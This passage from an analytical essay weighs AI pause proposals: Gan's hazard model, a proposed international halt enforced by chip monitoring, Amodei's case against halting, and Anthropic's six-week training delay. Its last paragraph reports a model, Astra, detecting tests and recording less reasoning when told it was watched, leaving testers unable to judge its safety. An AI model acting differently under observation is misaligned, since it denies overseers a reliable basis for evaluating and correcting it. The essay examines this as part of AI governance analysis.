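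Gan also gives a policy that would work. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original 18-month path a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after the first year it has four times as much. It can then repeat the original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. Customers would get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, another version of the policy would reduce that loss to 4.1 per cent.

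The numbers are much less reliable than the reasoning. Gan takes most of the scenario from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, including the 75 per cent and a judgement that strict safety rules would reduce it to about 40 per cent. He calculates productivity by treating that reduction as the result of a year's pause. On that assumption, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, but this is a guess based on another guess, and Gan says the figures are not estimates.

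The ceiling also assumes somebody can measure the hazard. METR's reviewers were unsure whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk at all, let alone distinguish a risk of 1.6 per cent a month from one of 3 per cent. The paper's practical lesson is to measure how much safety research reduces risk before promising both a safety standard and a date.

### The case for a halt

Gan's deadline exists because a rival could overtake a leader that waits. In his companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before its rival overtakes it, though that figure mostly reflects the catch-up time he assumes in the model. An agreement with the rival could allow a much longer wait.

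In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt to AI development that could last for decades. They work with Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, and think AI companies are not on track to solve alignment in time. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since nuclear regulators and others take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did, so the halt would have to cover the whole world.

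The United States and China would lead the coalition. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than some well-known 2025 models needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computation, the coalition would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

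Inspectors would check compliance by monitoring the chips. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement in stages. This is sensible because the agreement is itself unproven. Nobody has shown that inspectors can find nearly all the world's advanced chips, or tell forbidden training from permitted use reliably enough for two rivals to trust the result. Governments could test both before anyone stops training, and a chip register would still be useful if the talks failed.

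Other researchers want to stop sooner and negotiate afterwards. Paul Christiano called in November 2026 for a pause until alignment and security are much better, as thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the AI Futures Project would prefer the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan has a clear fallback, but a government might find it hard to judge when the talks had failed.

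### The case against a halt

Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) wants AI development to slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

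The first argument is strong against a pause by one company or country, but much weaker against one that included China and that both sides could verify. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause by all the relevant parties. He also complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Without such an explanation, there is no stated result that would trigger the promised stop.

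Scher and colleagues admit that a worldwide halt would also give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. A columnist made a similar criticism in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, writing that the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to pause for a couple of years read "a bit like a fairy tale".

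Ending a halt could also be dangerous, because companies that had kept accumulating chips could then advance very quickly. Governments would also need to agree on what counts as safe enough. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. That is a reasonable aim but a poor test, because a few determined researchers on either side could dispute for years whether consensus existed.

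A halt is easiest to justify if safety research will take many years and the first serious failure would be final. If the research needs only a year or two, a slowdown no longer than the American lead might achieve most of the benefit with far fewer political obstacles. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the research will take, and neither has a measurement of research productivity that could settle the question.

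### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

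Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Because Anthropic's other research continued, much of its progress could still go ahead.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have more effect if the company keeps doing it, because the wait would apply to each successive model. It would then postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would postpone AI that can automate AI research by about two months and AI that can do office work by three and a half to five months.

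If Gan's invented rate already applied, two or three extra days of ordinary safety research would remove less than 1 per cent of later hazard, while stopping all capability research for six weeks would remove about 11 per cent. But the number of days doesn't measure the whole benefit, because some work, such as better protection against theft, makes the next model safer whenever it arrives, and Anthropic may put more people than usual on safety in those weeks.

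Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic's October stock market prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, which makes it more believable that the delay is real. Still, the company hasn't published the standard that must be met before it goes ahead with its next model.

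### Something to test

In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said proposals in 2023 to pause AI made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in relevant ways, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

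Suppose the engineers in the lake example find a smaller lake where a two-month trial would show for certain whether their method works. If it fails, they will use a second method with an independent 0.6 chance of working. The village's chance of safety is then 0.83, compared with 0.65 after two months of research alone. This is almost as high as after 23 months of research without a trial. The benefit depends on the small lake behaving like the large one, and Yudkowsky doubts the corresponding assumption for AI, that tests on weaker systems show how stronger ones will behave.

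Gan's model gives only limited support to the view that developers should get as close to dangerous AI as they can and then stop. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this view among the common arguments against slowing down earlier, and Bostrom's advice about the harbour is similar. In Gan's basic scenario, where early lessons keep their value, pausing immediately is best, and a pause that begins in the last month or so makes things worse because the model already running is so dangerous. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best time for a year's pause is just after month nine. Pausing then leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for pausing immediately. A planner who is unsure of the right moment should therefore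 prefer to pause early, provided that researchers can already learn something useful from current models.

Extra time helps little if researchers can't trust their tests. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. The pause gave the company time to tighten security and run more safety tests. But about half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.
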